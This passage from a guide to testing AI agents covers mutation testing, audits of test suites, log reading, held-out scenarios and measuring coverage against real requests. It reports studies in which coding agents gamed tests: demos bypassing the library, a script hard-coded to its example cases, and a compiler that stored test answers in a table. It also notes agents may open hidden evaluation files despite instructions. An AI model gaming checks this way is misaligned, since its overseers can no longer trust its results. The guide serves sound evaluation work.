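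With an agent, the tester can damage the instructions, the tools or the policy document. Agents vary from run to run, so the tester should first run the undamaged agent several times and note which scenarios it passes reliably. A damaged version counts as caught if it fails any of those scenarios.

Suppose the shop makes 20 damaged versions of its refund agent and the suite catches 13. Among the 13 are a version without the gift policy, one that refunds the full price of an order that was already partly refunded, and one that gives up when the order lookup times out. The mutation score is 13/20, or 65%. The seven survivors are more useful than the score:

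| Damage | Why the version survived | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the identity check | Every customer in the suite is who they claim to be | Add an impostor |
| Accepts returns for 60 days instead of 30 | Every late order is at least three months old | Add an order that is 31 days old |
| Repeats a payment that timed out without checking whether it went through | Only the order lookup ever times out | Make the payment tool time out |
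| Tells gift recipients what their present cost | The criteria cover the refund records, not what the agent reveals | Check the conversation too |
| Refuses late returns without giving a reason | The criterion requires only that no refund takes place | Require an explanation |
| Forgets one confirmation email in ten | By luck, it sent the email in all eight scenarios that check for one | Run each scenario five times |
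| Lacks the instruction to keep refunds within the order total | The payment tool blocks larger refunds anyway | None |

The first three passed because the suite had no scenario in which the damage would matter. For example, the shop's table of factors included "order lookup times out", but nobody had thought about the payment tool timing out. The next two were tested with the right customers but passed because the criteria did not cover what they did wrong. Adding more scenarios with the same criteria would not have caught them.

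A version of the agent that randomly omits one email in ten has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of passing all eight checks. Running each scenario five times gives 40 checks, which lowers that chance to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

The last survivor is harmless because the payment tool's code enforces the limit, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out of the score, which becomes 13/19, or 68%. Someone has to read the survivors to find such cases, since no program can identify all of them.

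There is also a cheaper version that damages the record of a run instead of the agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes replaying saved τ-bench conversations through the benchmark's scoring code. A passing run scored 1. With one database entry corrupted, or one required answer changed, it scored 0. This uses no AI model at all, so a shop could do it hundreds of times. It tests only the pass criteria, however, and can't reveal a missing scenario. (The same researchers fed the scoring code empty runs, and 5 of the 115 shop tasks passed.)

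A more serious limitation of mutation testing is that a tester can delete only rules that exist. The shop's original agent had no rule about gifts, so no damaged version could have lost one. The original 60 scenarios might have caught all 20 damaged versions of that agent while the agent itself still failed to help the woman with the jumper. Whoever writes the list of damage will also leave out faults they have never seen, so the shop should ask its support staff what goes wrong and add that to the list.

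### Whether mutation scores predict real faults

The method assumes that programmers mostly write code that is nearly right, and that tests catching small slips will also catch most bigger mistakes. Researchers have checked these assumptions against faults that developers later found and fixed.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (René Just and colleagues, 2014) covers 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that exposed the real fault also caught common kinds of artificial faults. For 17%, no artificial fault was a good match. Test suites that caught more artificial faults also tended to catch more real ones, even after accounting for how much of the code each suite ran.

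Mike Papadakis and colleagues reported less encouraging results in 2018. They pointed out that a larger suite catches more faults, both real and artificial, so the two counts rise together. Among suites of the same size, the mutation score was only weakly related to the detection of real faults. But the suites with the highest scores caught significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size.

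For a team with a single suite, the two results suggest that it is worth raising the score by fixing the gaps that survivors reveal, but that a score such as 65% is a poor forecast of how many real faults the suite will catch. Both studies are about ordinary programs. The assumption that faults are small slips seems weaker for agents, because a shop that never thought about gifts has not made a slip in any rule. For agents, the share of real faults with no artificial match could easily be higher than 17%.

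### An audit of AtCoder's tests

Someone other than the author can also check a suite directly, by looking for wrong answers that it accepts. The most thorough example is an audit of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site that accepts contestants' programs if they pass hidden tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (August 2026) asked five AI coding agents to write better tests for 106 of the site's problems.

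For each problem, an auditing agent saw the problem statement and one correct human-written solution. It did not see AtCoder's tests or verdicts, or any of the programs under audit. It could write up to 50 test inputs, which the researchers then ran on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

A program that gave an unexpected answer was only a suspect, because the new test could itself be wrong. To confirm a finding, Xie and colleagues required several things:

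1. *A trustworthy expected answer.* Eight accepted solutions to the problem ran on the same input, and their majority answer became the expected one. The solution that the auditing agent had seen was one of the eight, so it could not decide the result alone.
2. *A legal input.* The problem statement limits what a program may receive. An AI model wrote a checker from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge. The checker had to accept every official test input and reject an empty one before anyone used it.
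3. *A repeatable failure.* The program had to fail again on the same machine.
4. *A wider vote.* Up to 80 other accepted programs voted on the answer, and the researchers dropped the finding if most sided with the suspect. They also dropped differences due only to rounding.

The agent built on OpenAI's Codex flagged 746 programs. AtCoder's tests had already caught 10 of these for being too slow, and 7 failures did not repeat. The wider vote removed 125 and rounding removed 15, leaving 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited. As a final check, an AI model that had not seen the expected answers wrote new solutions to the problems, and none contradicted a finding.

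One of the wrong programs was supposed to find the longest repeated stretch of text. Given "aa", it answered 0 instead of 1.

The other four agents each found between 514 and 597 wrong programs. All five together found 906, or 4.4%, so even the best agent missed about a third of them. The researchers call 906 a minimum, partly because they discarded another 1,094 suspects that failed only on illegal inputs.

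AtCoder's own tests did better on another set of programs, 26,682 wrong submissions that the site had originally rejected. In Xie and colleagues' rerun, the official tests caught 93.6% of these, the agents' tests between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs 82.7%. The official tests also rejected 1,136 wrong programs that the Codex agent's tests missed. This set favours the official tests because it contains only programs the site had already rejected, just as a set of accepted programs favours anyone looking for the official tests' mistakes. The researchers conclude that the official tests are still the stronger single test suite and that the agents' tests should supplement them.

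The Codex agent also came up with something close to mutation testing on its own. On all 106 problems, it wrote incorrect solutions and looked for inputs that would expose them. This may not have mattered much, since in a separate experiment, withholding such solutions from an agent barely reduced what its later test inputs caught.

Most of the certification depends on features that a shop does not have. Each problem has an exact statement and one correct output for every legal input, and Xie and colleagues left out problems that allow several answers. They also had many accepted solutions to vote on disputed cases. A shop has no statement that defines which customers are "legal", and it does not have eight working refund agents written by different people. The audit therefore measured only evaluation gaps and could not find requirements missing from the problem statement.

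Even with exact statements, voting went badly wrong on one problem. Most of the 200 accepted programs contradicted the majority of the original eight on that problem, which accounted for 123 of the 125 findings that the wider vote removed. If a shop asked eight AI models whether a polite refusal was acceptable, a clear majority could likewise give the wrong answer.

The shop could still borrow the basic arrangement. It could show an AI auditor the refund policy and one well-handled conversation, but not the scenarios, and ask for requests that a bad agent would mishandle in ways a careless suite might miss. Two staff members would then separately decide the right outcome for each request. Anthropic also judges a test case by whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

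### Good solutions that fail

A suite that rejected every agent would catch all the damaged versions, so a team also has to check that good agents pass. An author can fail a good agent by overlooking a valid solution, as happened with the τ²-bench flight booking that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed". The expected outcome was a refusal, because the airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets. When Anthropic released the model, it explained that Opus 4.5 had noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades, and changes to tickets in a higher cabin. The model upgraded the passenger and then changed the flights.

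The pass criterion called for an unchanged database, so the agent failed. An agent that did nothing would have passed.

Whether the agent deserved to pass depends on what the airline wants. Anthropic calls the result a better solution for the user, which seems fair, since the passenger got the flights and the airline got the price of an upgrade. But an airline that meant to prevent changes to cheap tickets might call it a loophole. The test's author had not decided whether to allow it, having not foreseen the possibility. A useful response to such a failure is to ask the policy's owner, then change either the policy or the criterion.

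Other wrong rejections are simple mistakes in the tasks or their grading. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after repairs and with software that restricted it less. Anthropic also mentions METR tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, found many such faults.

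Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known good result that passes every check, to prove that the task can be passed. If a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task probably broken. It also advises against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid solutions that nobody planned for.

One reference solution can't show that a criterion accepts other good solutions. A shop could have two experienced support workers handle each scenario in the agent's place, using the same tools. If one offers an exchange, the other offers store credit, and the suite fails one of them, either the criterion is too strict or the staff disagree about the policy.

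Making a criterion stricter tends to make the judge reject more correct conversations. When Im gave the policy document to the strongest judge, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. A team that tuned its judge only on bad agents would have chosen this setup without seeing those errors.

### Reading the logs

All these checks treat a run as a pass or a fail. A *log* records everything the agent received, did and produced during a run, so reading it can show why the run passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read logs from 13 AI models on τ-bench's airline tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026).

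They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated user ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. In one task, for example, the passenger had different names in different places.

The average score across the 13 models was nearly twice as high on the 25 sound tasks (40.0%) as on all 50 (20.8%). These scores are pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

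However, the search could find only undeserved failures, because it started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the AI models that helped read the logs looked only for that kind of error. It would have missed a silent agent's undeserved passes.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids. The logs also show that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, even though their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. Transferring a customer unnecessarily and giving away money both count as failures, though giving away money is far more expensive. Both models are old now, but any pass rate can hide this kind of difference.

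AI models can do much of the reading. Of the 25 tasks the researchers listed as faulty, GPT-5 found 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. They also flagged 12 and 9 tasks, respectively, that the researchers considered sound, so a person still had to check. People also disagree about which tasks are faulty. Amazon's earlier audit flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them on the researchers' list, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a corrected version on a Princeton leaderboard, keeps 26 tasks.

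Running the shop's 25 scenarios five times each produces 125 logs. At three minutes per log, a support worker could read them all in a little over six hours. If she has less time, she should start with the runs that passed because the agent refused, and check whether it looked up the order first.

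## Keeping some scenarios hidden during development

The support worker who reads those 125 logs will find faults. The product staff will then edit the agent's instructions and rerun the scenarios, and after enough rounds the agent will pass all 25. Some of the edits will have made it better at its job, but others will only have helped it pass those 25 scenarios.

Suppose the agent fails scenario 3, in which a man returns a Christmas coat that the order lookup still lists as undelivered. The staff could tell the agent to ask whether a parcel has arrived whenever the record looks out of date, or to believe customers who got a coat for Christmas. Either edit would make the agent pass, but only the first would help the next customer, who is returning a kettle from her wedding list. An agent *fits* its scenarios to the extent that it does better on them than on similar ones that nobody used while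 revising it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting.

A reused test set can make changes look better than they are, even if nobody writes a silly rule. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A team that tries eight versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one that was lucky. Every further round gives a useless change another chance to look useful. And each new version depends on earlier results from the same scenarios, so passing them again is no longer independent evidence.

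Held-out scenarios show whether an agent has been fitted to the scenarios used in development. If the agent passes 100% of the scenarios its developers worked with and 80% of similar ones they never saw, the first figure overstates the agent's reliability. Three studies from 2026 show how large the difference can be when AI coding agents do the revising, although each measures something slightly different.

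### A library that its own demo ignored

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI in a different web framework. The table lets people sort rows and resize columns. The agents had to build it as a reusable library that other programmers could add to their own pages. A library has no page of its own to click on, so the 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use it.

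The agents were GitHub's Copilot running on Claude Opus 4.7 and on GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 attempts. Where the tests were available, an agent could run them any number of times and see which passed, but could not read their code.

| Condition | Attempts | Tests passed | Attempts in which the demo did the library's work |
|---|---|---|---|
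| No tests available | 6 | 148 to 189 | none |
| Tests available, with advice not to treat them as the goal | 6 | five at 221 or 222, one at 161 | 2 |
| Tests available, without that advice | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, and the researchers wrote demos to score them. With the tests, 11 of 12 attempts got perfect or nearly perfect scores. (The agent that scored 161 never ran the tests.) But in 7 of the 12, the demo contained its own code for at least one main function, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version was missing or unused.

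To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries by replacing a function's code with code that does nothing, then reran the tests for that function. In one GPT-5.5 attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library could not have been doing the resizing. In a Claude attempt with the same perfect score, only 17 of the 29 still passed. They found 12 functions that a library contained but its demo did not use, and disabling them never changed a result.

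The task description had asked for reusable parts, not "monolithic demos", so the evaluation had missed a stated requirement. It took a different kind of check to find the problem. Another 222 hidden tests of the same demos would probably have missed it too, because the demos behaved correctly.

Supplying the tests also helped. Four Claude attempts passed all 222 with a library that the demo actually used, a better result than any attempt without the supplied tests. But Claude wrote no tests of its own in those four, whereas it wrote 10 or 11 test files in each attempt where none were supplied.

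The study covered only two agents and one task. With the tests available, GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of six attempts and Claude in two of six, a difference that could easily be chance. The apparent effect of the advice could also easily be chance, and the two sets of instructions differed in other ways too. The study shows that agents can bypass the library when the tests are available, but Ma and colleagues leave open how often they do.

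### Agents that worked on the examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shop's situation because its coding agents build other agents. In the ten creation tasks, the builder gets two example cases and a written requirement for an agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions about a database. It can submit up to ten versions and receives scores and comments on the examples. The researchers then freeze the delivered agent and run it on six cases the builder has never seen, and an AI judge scores the results from 0 to 100.

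The 50 creation runs averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases. The eleven that ended development with a score of 90 or more on the examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

One of the eleven was a database agent built by Qwen3.6, a fairly small model. The agent was a 2,073-line script that never called an AI model. It looked for phrases from the two examples, ran queries written for them, and scored 96 at the end of development. It failed all six unseen cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None".

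Fitting explains only part of the fall from 90 to 9.9. Of the 270 unseen executions that left a record, 157 scored zero because the agent crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing valid. Some crashes came from fitting, as the database agent's did, but others had ordinary causes, such as trying to install software into a folder that the rules made read-only. The unseen cases also test parts of the requirement that the two examples leave out, so an agent could fail them because its builder never implemented those parts, whether or not the builder fitted it to the examples.

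The five optimization tasks give a cleaner measure. There the builder starts with an agent that already works and tries to raise its score, and the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. Across 25 runs, the chosen version gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. About 11 points of apparent improvement therefore failed to carry over. Part of this is luck in choosing the best version on as few as 10 cases. But in 14 of the runs the builder had also tailored its agent to the visible cases, and in one of those the agent gained 59.4 points on them while losing 15.1 on the rest. (Single results are noisy. On that benchmark, remeasuring the unchanged starting agent gave scores with a standard deviation of about 21 points.)

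Hiding every case would be a mistake, though, because a builder needs some cases to check its work against. In a side experiment with three builds per condition, Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples for the paper-translation task. Every build given no examples scored zero on the unseen cases, while the average was 34.3 with two examples and 33.2 with four.

Revising an agent against tests does not always produce a large gap between its results on visible and hidden tests. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a coding agent rewrites another agent's prompt until the visible tests pass. Successful runs then passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests for the first versions of the specifications and 78% for the second versions. Those averages leave out the unsuccessful runs, but they suggest that a detailed specification and a thorough set of visible tests can limit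 overfitting to the visible tests.

### Longer programs and weaker models

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires, so a program that meets the specification passes both. The gap is

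gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Every model tested passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished the models. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and two things were associated with a larger gap between visible and hidden scores.

Program length was one factor in the size of the gap. The gap that only one run in ten exceeds grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), since some short programs are intricate and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

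Weaker models also had larger gaps, though even the strongest had some. More revision did not reliably narrow the gap. In an earlier study by the same group, on speeding up code for graphics chips, the difference between apparent and real success grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a machine. The coding agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure dropped it because it scored lower on the visible tests, which means the cheat could be selected without anyone intending it.

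Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but that label seems too broad. Their hidden tests are harder than the visible ones, so a mediocre program written in good faith would also do worse on them. Their follow-up supports this objection. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Some agents had lacked a reason to make the features work together, while others apparently couldn't do it.

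### What hidden scenarios by the same authors miss

Another compiler in the same paper had a different problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and it passed when the team tested it against a well-known collection of more than 900 valid C programs. It passed only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the failures came from accepting programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The collection had no invalid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler would reject them.

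Hiding part of the collection would not have helped, because the people who wrote it had chosen to test only valid programs. If the team had set aside 200 of the 900 programs, the compiler would probably have done well on them.

The same would have happened at the shop. If the three product staff had hidden 20 of their original 60 scenarios, all 20 would have been about buyers. The agent could have passed every one, and it would still have politely refused the woman with the jumper.

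Held-out scenarios by the same authors can therefore reveal fitting, but they share the authors' blind spots. Seeing both takes a third score, from a fair sample of real requests. Suppose the shop's revised agent gets these results:

| Tested on | Pass rate | Drop | Main cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible scenarios | 100% | | |
| Held-out scenarios by the same authors | 92% | 8 points | fitting |
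| A sample of real requests | 84% | 8 points | what the authors missed |

The total drop is the sum of the two:

100 − 84 = (100 − 92) + (92 − 84)

At 10,000 conversations a month, a shop would expect no failures based on the visible scenarios, 800 based on the held-out ones, and 1,600 based on real requests. If it stopped at the held-out scenarios, it would feel it had been careful but would expect only half the failures it was going to get.

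The second drop is about the size we would expect from the shop's earlier figures. If the agent fails 8% of the 85% of requests that resemble a scenario, and 60% of the rest, it fails 15.8% overall. Kinds of request missing from the scenarios could explain the whole drop, although in practice some of it would come from customers writing less clearly than the scenario writers do, or from systems behaving worse than they did in testing.

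To reduce the first drop, the staff should replace narrow edits, like the one about Christmas coats, with general ones, and use more varied visible scenarios. To reduce the second, they need scenarios from people who know things the staff don't. Hiding more of their own scenarios would let the staff measure the first drop more precisely but would not help with the second.

The sum always works, but the labels in the last column are correct only under three conditions. All three sets must use the same pass criteria and the same judge. The same people must have written the visible and held-out scenarios. If product staff wrote one set and support staff the other, the first drop would reflect both fitting and differences between the two groups of writers. The visible and held-out sets must also be equally hard, which SpecBench's are not.

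The shop can check the last condition by running the agent on both sets before revising it. If the unrevised agent passes 70% of the visible scenarios and 68% of the held-out ones, the held-out set was 2 points harder from the start, and fitting explains about 6 of the 8 points. The revisions still helped a lot, raising the pass rate on unseen scenarios from 68% to 92%, though this gain is smaller than the one on the visible scenarios.

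### How many to hide

About 40 hidden scenarios are enough for a team that only wants to know whether its agent has overfitted to the scenarios used in development. If the agent has an 8% chance of failing each hidden scenario, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% with 12 scenarios and 95% with 36.

Measuring the size of the drop takes more scenarios. A result of 92 passes out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%. The second drop, between held-out scenarios and real requests, is harder to measure because both scores are uncertain. With 100 of each, the 8-point drop has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it might not exist. With 400 of each, the margin is about 4.5 points. Most teams will be able to say that both drops exist and roughly which is larger, but they should not quote either to the nearest point.

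A small visible set can also miss real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for an AI fact-checker each got 16 of 24 development examples right, so those scores gave no basis for choosing between them. On 120 held-out examples, one prompt got 10 more right than the other, a difference of 8.34 points.

The refund shop has only 25 scenarios, so it can't set aside 40, but it has used very few of the 729 combinations in its table of factors. It could draw 80 more rows at random, have an AI model draft the stories, and have the original authors correct them and write the pass criteria. Half of the new scenarios, chosen at random, would join the visible set, and the other half would stay hidden. The fair comparison is between these two halves, because the first 25 scenarios include many deliberately simple cases. Two versions of the same story should go in the same half,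 and so should the two scenarios of a pair. Otherwise, the hidden set will contain near-copies of visible scenarios.

### Who may see the results

Barring whoever revises the agent from reading the hidden scenarios is not enough, because test results also reveal information about them. In *Building to the Test*, the agents saw test names and which tests passed, but not the test code. Claude ran the tests between 35 and 114 times per attempt.

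Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set out a theorem that shows how much the form of the feedback matters. Let *n* be the number of hidden scenarios, and let *M* be the number of different sequences of feedback that the developers could have received. Then, with 95% confidence, the agent's score on the hidden set differs from its true pass rate on scenarios of that kind by at most

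√( ln(2*M* / 0.05) / 2*n* )

*M* matters because each sequence of feedback could have led the developers to a different agent, and the guarantee has to hold for all of those agents at once. Ten answers of "better" or "not better" can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. Ten overall scores out of 100 can form 101¹⁰. Applied to the shop, the formula gives these margins:

| What the developers learn before the final score | 100 hidden scenarios | 400 hidden scenarios |
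|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 points | 7 points |
| "Better" or "not better", ten times | 23 points | 12 points |
| The overall score, ten times | 50 points | 28 points |
| Every scenario's result, ten times | no guarantee | no guarantee |

These are worst-case limits, and actual overfitting is usually much smaller. Bertran and colleagues point out that researchers have reused public benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, and the agents did at least as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores. However, their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and chance affects results much more in a set of 100.

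The shop would probably do best to give the hidden scenarios to a support worker who does not edit the agent. When the staff have a serious candidate, she runs the scenarios on it and tells them only whether it beats the current version. If coding agents edit the shop's agent, the files should be kept where the coding agents cannot open them, since they may not follow an instruction not to look. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

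The person who keeps the scenarios hidden will sometimes have to reveal one. If a hidden run shows the agent paying a stranger, for example, she should show the staff that run before anyone releases the agent, then move the scenario to the visible set and write a hidden replacement.

She should also read some of the hidden runs that passed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that new inputs can expose memorised cases but still miss a fault in the judge if the same judge scores them. An agent that has learned to sound reassuring may get undeserved passes on both the visible and hidden scenarios, in which case its score won't drop on the hidden ones.

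### When a hidden set wears out

Each decision based on a hidden set makes that set less reliable for judging later changes. Sun and colleagues measured this by having an AI model propose improvements to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With some of the usual methods for deciding which changes to accept, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on fresh data. The researchers' own method accepted no false improvements and ended with nearly the same performance. It reports only whether a change was accepted or rejected, but it also requires stronger evidence in later rounds, so the result can't be credited to the limited feedback alone.

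Under that second precaution, the evidence required keeps growing while the number of scenarios stays the same, so a small set quickly stops being useful. With 100 scenarios, even a real improvement soon becomes impossible to prove. StrongDM's coding loop uses the hidden scenarios' results in every round, because it runs until they pass.

A team should decide in advance how many times it will use a hidden set. Given the margins above, ten yes-or-no decisions is a reasonable limit for a set of 100 scenarios, and the limit should be lower for a set of 40. If anyone edits the agent after reading the failures, those scenarios are no longer hidden, even if the team hasn't reached the limit. The team should also keep a separate set that nobody touches until just before a release, because by then the regular hidden set has become part of development.

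The staff can test whether repeated use has made the hidden set less informative. The people who wrote it write a new set under the same instructions, and the support worker runs the agent on both sets together. If the agent passes 97% of the old scenarios and 88% of the new ones, the old set has probably become less informative, although with 40 scenarios in each set, a difference that size could be luck. The staff can then move the old scenarios into the visible suite, where they will catch faults that come back.

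## Comparing the suite with real requests

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that 85% of the shop's requests resemble at least one scenario. To measure the actual share, somebody has to read real conversations. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, but a random 400 are enough for a useful estimate, and reading them takes about 20 hours at three minutes each.

### Measuring the covered share

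The order of the steps matters:

1. *Draw the conversations at random.* Every conversation from the past month should have the same chance of selection, including those that customers abandoned after one message. The latest 400 would cover little more than a day, and one late delivery van could account for half of them.
2. *Write down what each customer wanted, before looking at the suite.* One sentence is enough, covering who is asking, what they want and anything unusual. A reader fresh from the scenarios will tend to find them in the conversations, and "my sister ordered this for me and it's too small" turns into "wrong size".
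3. *Match each conversation to a scenario, or to none.* A scenario matches if an agent would have to do the same things to pass it as to help this customer. If being about a refund were enough, all 400 would match.
4. *Go back to the unmatched conversations first.* They show the suite's blind spots directly.

Suppose 340 of the 400 match a scenario. The covered share is 340/400, or 85%, and the usual formula gives its 95% margin of error:

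1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The true share is therefore probably between 81.5% and 88.5%. This margin of 3.5 points would double to 7 with only 100 conversations and halve to 1.75 with 1,600.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. Matching conversations to scenarios also takes judgment, and someone who wrote the scenarios may be too generous. Suppose she wrongly matches 25% of the conversations that no scenario covers and misses 2% of the real matches. If the true covered share is *c*, she will measure 0.98*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*), so a measured share of 0.85 means a true share of only about 0.82. Somebody who wrote none of the scenarios should do the matching, and a second person should repeat some of it.

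The 60 unmatched conversations also show how well the agent handles requests that nobody planned for. If it mishandled 36 of them, the estimated failure rate would be 60%, give or take 12 points, the same rate assumed earlier. The suite now includes gift recipients, so these 60 would mostly involve situations the staff still haven't thought of, such as a customer who has cancelled the card used to pay for the order.

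### Weighting by frequency and by harm

The covered share counts every conversation equally. That makes it a measure of how many customers the suite represents, but some failures are much worse than others. The staff can put a rough cost on each, counting money, time and lost custom:

| Conversations | Number in the sample | Cost of failing one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a scenario | 340 | £5 on average | £1,700 |
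| "When will my money arrive?" | 18 | £2 | £36 |
| Customer has cancelled the card that paid | 9 | £20 | £180 |
| A stranger ordered on the customer's account | 1 | £300 | £300 |
| Other unmatched | 32 | £12 on average | £384 |

By number of conversations, the suite covers 85%. By cost, it covers £1,700 out of £2,600, or 65%.

The best scenario to write next also depends on the measure. A scenario about when the money will arrive would add 4.5 points to the ordinary covered share but only about 1 point to the share by cost. A scenario about the stranger's order would add a quarter of a point to the ordinary share and 11.5 points to the share by cost.

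If the staff have time to write only one scenario, it should probably be the stranger's order. But the £300 is a guess, and one such case in 400 conversations could mean anything from fewer than one a month to nearly 140. The ordinary share is the better figure to report because it doesn't depend on guessed costs, though the share by cost is more useful for deciding which scenarios to write.

Rare and expensive requests may not turn up in 400 conversations at all. The staff can read extra ones from a risky group, such as orders over £200, as long as they correct for it afterwards. If that group makes up 5% of conversations and the suite covers 60% of it, compared with 86% of the rest, the overall covered share is

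0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 86% = 84.7%

however many they read from each group.

### Labelling what went wrong

Readers also need to record where the agent failed. If they start with a checklist, they will find only the kinds of failure on it, and it probably has the same blind spots as the suite. It is better to start with plain notes, such as "told her the buyer must write in, didn't say the buyer could ask for a gift exchange". After about 50 notes, a reader can group similar ones, name each group, and go through all 400 conversations again to count the failures in each group.

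Social scientists call this open and axial coding. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, used it to analyse interviews with nine people who build products on language models. Each participant had judged an AI model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from 100 tweets, while a tool turned those judgments into automatic checks.

The participants kept changing their minds about what counted as a good answer. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad answer, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most entries were proper nouns. One of those two also admitted marking some answers as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

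Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People have to judge answers to discover the criteria they need for judging them. More time might not have given the participants stable criteria, because they were adapting them to the model's answers, and a new model would answer differently. The study was small, and its task was much simpler than a refund conversation. But the finding fits Krentsel and colleagues' argument that people can often judge a case before they can state the rule behind it.

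Criteria drift can help the shop by revealing missing requirements. For example, a support worker might realise at conversation 150 that a refusal should always mention what the buyer can do. But she judged the first 149 conversations by the old rule, so she has to go back to them. One participant thought everybody should have to look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

Some changes in judgment have no such reason. Two later studies, neither about agents, measured this by showing people the same item twice without telling them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of prose style, one annotator repeated 61 of 80 labels and the other repeated 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of the phrases from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026),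 a person rating the fairness of AI answers gave the same score 54.2% of the time and a score within one point 86.1% of the time.

The shop can hide 40 repeats among its 400 conversations and see how many labels change. It can also shuffle the conversations, so that a reader who becomes stricter over the week is stricter with every kind of request alike. This keeps comparisons between kinds fair, but the covered share would still rise or fall with the reader's strictness.

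### Summarising conversations that staff cannot read

A sample of 400 conversations gives the same margin of error whether a company has 10,000 or 10 million. But reviewers have to read far more than 400 to find rare needs, and the company may have promised customers that its staff won't read their messages.

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system of the same name as a way to find uses of an AI assistant that nobody thought to look for. An AI model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar requests have similar numbers, and groups similar summaries together. A model then names and describes each group, and Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for people to browse.

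To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In real traffic, the groups it found included people asking for dream interpretations and people who wanted a Dungeon Master for their role-playing game. A benchmark author might easily leave out such requests.

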